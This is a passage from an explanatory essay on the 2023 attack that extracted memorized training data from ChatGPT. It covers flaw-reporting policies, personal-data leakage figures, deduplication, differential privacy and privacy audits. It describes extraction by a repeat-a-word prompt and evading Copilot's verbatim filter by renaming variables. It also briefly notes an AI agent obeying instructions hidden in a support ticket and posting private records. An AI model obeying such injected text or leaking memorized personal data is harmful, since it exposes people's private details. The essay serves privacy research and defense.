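In 2023 Nasr's team contacted each model's makers directly. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in a post, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that this informal approach often fails. Some researchers never report what they find because they fear legal action or don't know whom to tell. Others report a flaw to only one company when it affects several. The post summarizes *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields.

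Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often the bad output appears. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and would pay bounties for a wider range of flaws than most do now. A central body would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, hosting services and makers of apps built on the model, and would set the delay before publication. Such a body could have helped with the repetition attack, since Dropbox found that the attack also worked on other companies' models and popular open ones. But more people would have known about the flaw before anyone had a fix, a risk that Longpre and Appel acknowledge when transferable flaws are reported early.

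Company policies differ on whether training-data extraction is a security flaw. Microsoft, in its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, counts it as one if an attacker can use the model to infer its training data with enough confidence, and rates its severity by how sensitive the data are. Google's rules are less clear. Google (2023) listed the extraction of verbatim, sensitive training examples as a separate category in its bug bounty criteria. SecurityWeek reports that a newer Google bounty for AI products excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems but covers attacks that leak sensitive information. The 2023 attack fell under both rules, so a researcher with a similar finding might not know in advance which one would apply.

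OpenAI's policy for assigning entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, excludes flaws in model behaviour or content, such as jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). It does cover flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of OpenAI's data, which arguably include memorized training data. The policy asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until OpenAI has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and only then to agree on a publication date. Nasr's team worked to a fixed 90-day deadline. Without one, a flaw as hard to remove as memorization could stay secret for a long time, unless OpenAI accepted a filter as sufficient.

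In March 2026 the company added a bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists hijacked AI agents, leaks of its proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but does not mention training data. The company may reward other reports case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word forever would easily have met the second condition, because OpenAI could block the prompt. A researcher who reported only that the model had memorized people's contact details would have much more trouble meeting it.

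## What the result implies for training on sensitive data

Nasr and colleagues warn against training or deploying language models for privacy-sensitive uses "without extreme safeguards", but their evidence is about training data. A hospital that trains a model on patient records and lets other people query it runs the risk they describe. If a doctor instead pastes a patient's notes into a third-party chatbot, the risk is different unless the chatbot's maker later trains on the conversation.

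Nasr and his colleagues did not say what would count as an extreme safeguard. Their results show that alignment alone is not enough, because ChatGPT's alignment had hidden the memorized text without removing it. They ended the paper by cautioning anyone who trains on any dataset, "be it private, proprietary, or public". Their companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, added that extraction matters more when the data are more sensitive or original.

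Carlini (2025), a co-author of the paper, later put the advice more bluntly in a blog post, *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. He wrote that he wants to be able to tell hospitals and financial institutions "thou shalt not train on sensitive data". His wording makes no exception for safeguards, but the post is personal, so the paper's conditional wording is a better guide to what the group concluded.

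### Personal information in ChatGPT's output

The team checked 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal information. They searched for phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses by their usual patterns, and used a language model to find less regular cases, such as names, birthdays and email addresses written with "AT" instead of "@". They then looked up each item in their nine-terabyte corpus. In 16.9 percent of the outputs, they found personal information that was also in the corpus. Of the outputs that seemed to include personal information, 85.8 percent did.

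The second figure matters more to an attacker, who may have no such corpus. An attacker who assumed these details were real would usually have been right, even though language models can invent plausible phone numbers.

The first figure describes a model under attack, so it is little guide to ordinary conversations. It also counts outputs rather than people. The percentage works out to about 2,500 outputs, yet the team also reports recovering the details of "dozens of individuals". Perhaps the same details came out many times, or many of them belonged to businesses; the team doesn't explain the difference. The lookup was also looser than the team's 50-token test. A common name will turn up in nine terabytes of text whether or not the model memorized it, although a full email address is unlikely to match by accident. The attack clearly produced real personal details often, but the figures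 don't show how many people it exposed.

### Longer training and repeated text

Some of the risk depends on how developers train their models. A smaller model costs less to run, and developers can make up for its size by training it on more text. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on two trillion tokens outperforms a 13-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. But good text is scarce, so developers who want that much may have to train on the same data several times.

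The team's experiment on smaller models showed that extra passes over the training data make more of it extractable. Two models in the main study fit this pattern. LLaMA 7B, which Meta deliberately trained for longer than usual, yielded about 628,000 distinct memorized sequences per billion tokens of output, while OPT 6.7B, which had relatively little training, yielded about 109,000. The two models were also trained on different data, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. The team concluded that developers face a trade-off between protecting privacy and making models cheap to run.

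Deduplication, which means removing repeated text from the training data, ought to help, because models are much more likely to memorize text they see many times. The Pythia models allow a direct comparison because their developers trained each size with and without it:

| Model | Share of output memorized | Distinct sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia 1.4B** | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
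| **Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated** | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| **Pythia 6.9B** | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| **Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated** | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

The estimated total fell by 5 percent for the smaller model and barely changed for the larger one. Since these totals are extrapolations, even the 5 percent drop may not be meaningful. Both deduplicated models emitted memorized text slightly more often, which the team could not explain.

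Nasr and colleagues attributed the small benefit to deduplication that was too coarse. Carlini's post helps explain why, since an exact passage may occur only once while almost identical versions occur a million times. More thorough deduplication might therefore work better, but it would not protect a medical record that was in the data only once.

### Filters on the output

A developer can also leave memorized text in the model and try to keep it out of the output. Nasr had worked on this before the ChatGPT attack. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), he, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that checks each token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a ten-token string on a list taken from the training data, the model must choose another.

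The filter made the output less similar to the training data, but the models still produced passages that a reader would recognize as copies. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the original text. In a separate test without the filter, counting close copies along with exact ones increased measured memorization by up to a factor of two. The researchers cautioned that their cut-off for a close copy could include passages that weren't copies or miss some that were.

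Nasr tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which could block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of existing code. With this filter on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but when the prompt gave the variables French names, it wrote out the rest of the function with French names too.

This kind of filter is particularly poor at protecting personal data. To save memory, the researchers' list included only strings that occurred at least ten times in the training data, but a patient's details might occur only once. A full list would have taken about 40 gigabytes, which a company could store. Even with a full list, a phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, so a model could put it in a new sentence without triggering the filter.

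### Differential privacy and its cost

Unlike a filter, differential privacy does not require the developer to predict the attack. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, a paper Nasr co-wrote, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

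Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Suppose *D* includes a patient's record, *D*′ doesn't, and *S* is the set of all models that would output her phone number. If training without her record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, training with it has a chance of at most *e*ᵋ in a million, plus δ, which developers set very close to zero. When ε is 0, including her record can raise the chance by at most δ. When ε is 2, it can make the leak about seven times as likely, and when ε is 4, about 55 times.

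The usual way to make the effect of any single training example hard to detect is to change how the model learns. In ordinary training, each example adjusts the model's weights. Private training caps the size of each adjustment and adds random noise to the total, but the noise also obscures some of what the model is supposed to learn.

Google measured how much capability a model loses under differential privacy in *VaultGemma* (2025). It trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2. Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorization, while all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some. But VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a general-knowledge quiz, against 40 percent for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Some of that gap probably reflects Gemma 3's newer design. Google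 judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training data. For a person whose details are in seven sequences, the factor of *e*² becomes *e*¹⁴, which is over a million, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. A hospital would need to treat all of a patient's data as a single record.

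It could also start from a model trained on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on its patients' records. This would protect the patients but not the people described in the public text, and Google warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Some evidence suggests that the method works for the data it covers. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Ordinary models leaked them when they occurred 10 or 100 times, while the differentially private models never leaked any.

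### Testing the guarantee

A proof applies to the method as designed, and its guarantee can fail if the code contains a mistake. Much of Nasr's work therefore concerns audits, which attack a trained model to measure how much it leaks. Panda and colleagues created 1,000 artificial records, called canaries, and added a random half of them to the training data. They used the model's predictions to guess which canaries had been included. More accurate guesses raise the minimum value of ε that the audit can establish. Nasr had helped devise this procedure, which needs only one training run, in a 2023 paper.

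For small models with a guarantee of ε = 4, the best canaries showed that ε was at least about 1. An audit that found a value above 4 would have revealed a mistake in the training. The audit gives only a minimum, so the true leakage could be higher than 1. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have established a minimum no higher than 2.99.

Developers usually make canaries from random tokens, but Panda and colleagues detected far more canaries when they used tokens that appeared nowhere else in the training data. On one small model trained without differential privacy, they identified 49.6 percent of the new canaries and 4.2 percent of the random ones, at the same false-alarm rate. They concluded that developers who use random canaries will systematically underestimate leakage. This may partly explain why companies had reported little memorization while outside researchers were extracting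 a lot of it.

Audits of this kind failed to detect any leakage from differentially private models that had seen each canary only about once. Testers must also add the canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* points out that auditing a finished model this way therefore requires expensive retraining. Canaries made of strange tokens test for worst-case leakage, so patients may not learn much from the results about their own records. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) suggests that canaries closer to the private data might reassure patients more.

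### The objection that the text was already public

Nasr's team could confirm a passage only by finding it on the web, so everything they confirmed was already public. Carlini concedes that almost all of it was "rather boring boilerplate text" that appeared in many places. Extracting a copyright notice, for example, arguably does little harm.

Carlini replies that ChatGPT emitted boilerplate because it had trained on boilerplate, so a model trained on medical records would emit medical records. This is plausible, but the boilerplate is weaker evidence for it than he suggests. Boilerplate is the easiest text to memorize because it occurs so often, and most medical records don't occur that often. The argument is stronger when a hospital fine-tunes a model on a small set of records and trains on each one many times.

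The team's method also could not have detected a leak of private text. If ChatGPT had output somebody's unpublished email, the team would have found no match and counted it as not memorized. The lack of private documents in the results is therefore no evidence that the model had memorized none.

Public text can also be sensitive. Ippolito and colleagues made this point in 2022, and the email signatures from ChatGPT illustrate it. Taking down a web page that lists an old phone number doesn't remove the number from a model that has memorized it.

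### The objection that memorization gets too much attention

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, call verbatim leakage of pre-training data "overrated". They argue that developers usually make few passes over huge, varied public datasets, and that exact extraction typically requires a lot of repetition. They worry more about other leaks. An AI agent with access to a company's database can follow instructions hidden in a support ticket and post private records where an attacker can read them. A chatbot can work out where someone took an ordinary photograph. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a web page's hidden code, and people often use pets' names to recover passwords.

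They also classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92 percent dealt with just two kinds of risk. Only 48.4 percent of all the papers concerned leaks of training data, a category that includes work on differential privacy and stolen models. Another 43.6 percent concerned the exposure of users' chats, for example through a breach at the provider. Papers on agents and similar leaks made up 2 percent.

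These counts support the claim that researchers have neglected agents. They can't show that memorization is a minor risk, because the number of papers on a danger is a poor measure of the harm it does. Nasr and his co-authors could also answer that ChatGPT was widely used, and its training had apparently not reduced memorization enough to prevent the attack. But an attacker who wants a particular person's secrets would probably do better with an agent that can read that person's email than with a model that outputs random pieces of the web.

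The two sides largely agree about fine-tuning, the use that the 2023 warning was mainly about. Mireshghallah and Li accept that fine-tuning creates real memorization risks because it uses smaller datasets and makes more passes over them. They cite a study in which it raised memorization from 0–5 percent to 60–75 percent. Nasr and Mireshghallah have also worked together, co-writing a 2025 paper on membership inference.

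### What the laboratories report

Google's reports on its open Gemma models cite the 2023 paper. *Gemma* (2024) cites it to explain why Google tests models with the true openings of training passages, and *Gemma 2* (2024) cites it for the risk of extraction. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *VaultGemma* cite it for the test. These citations don't show that the paper caused Google to start testing, since Google had already published memorization results for earlier models. They also aren't fully independent, because Christopher Choquette-Choo worked on both the 2023 paper and VaultGemma.

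Google reports that Gemma 3 memorizes much less long text than the company's earlier models. Google also counted near-copies, as Ippolito and colleagues had recommended. These were about 24 times as common as exact copies, so a test for exact copies alone would have missed nearly all of the memorization.

The results for personal information have improved too. Google had filtered some personal data out of the first Gemma's training set, but the model still memorized some text that Google classed as potentially personal. For Gemma 3, an automatic detector found no personal information in any of the memorized outputs. The detector tends to flag too much text, which makes this result more convincing. But the test sampled the training data broadly and did not attack the model, so it could easily have missed details that occur on only a few pages.

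Other company practices are consistent with the 2023 warning, but there is no sign that it inspired them. According to Mireshghallah and Li, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on enterprise customers' data by default in autumn 2025. Business customers have their own reasons to demand this, such as protecting trade secrets.

For ordinary users, the trend was in the opposite direction. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they agreed. It then began using them unless people opted out, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who didn't opt out. OpenAI, Google and xAI also used consumer data by default, although Google excluded the prompts of some paying subscribers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make a conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. These chats often include medical symptoms, money troubles and relationship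 problems, which are much closer to the data Nasr and his co-authors were worried about than the web pages they extracted from ChatGPT.
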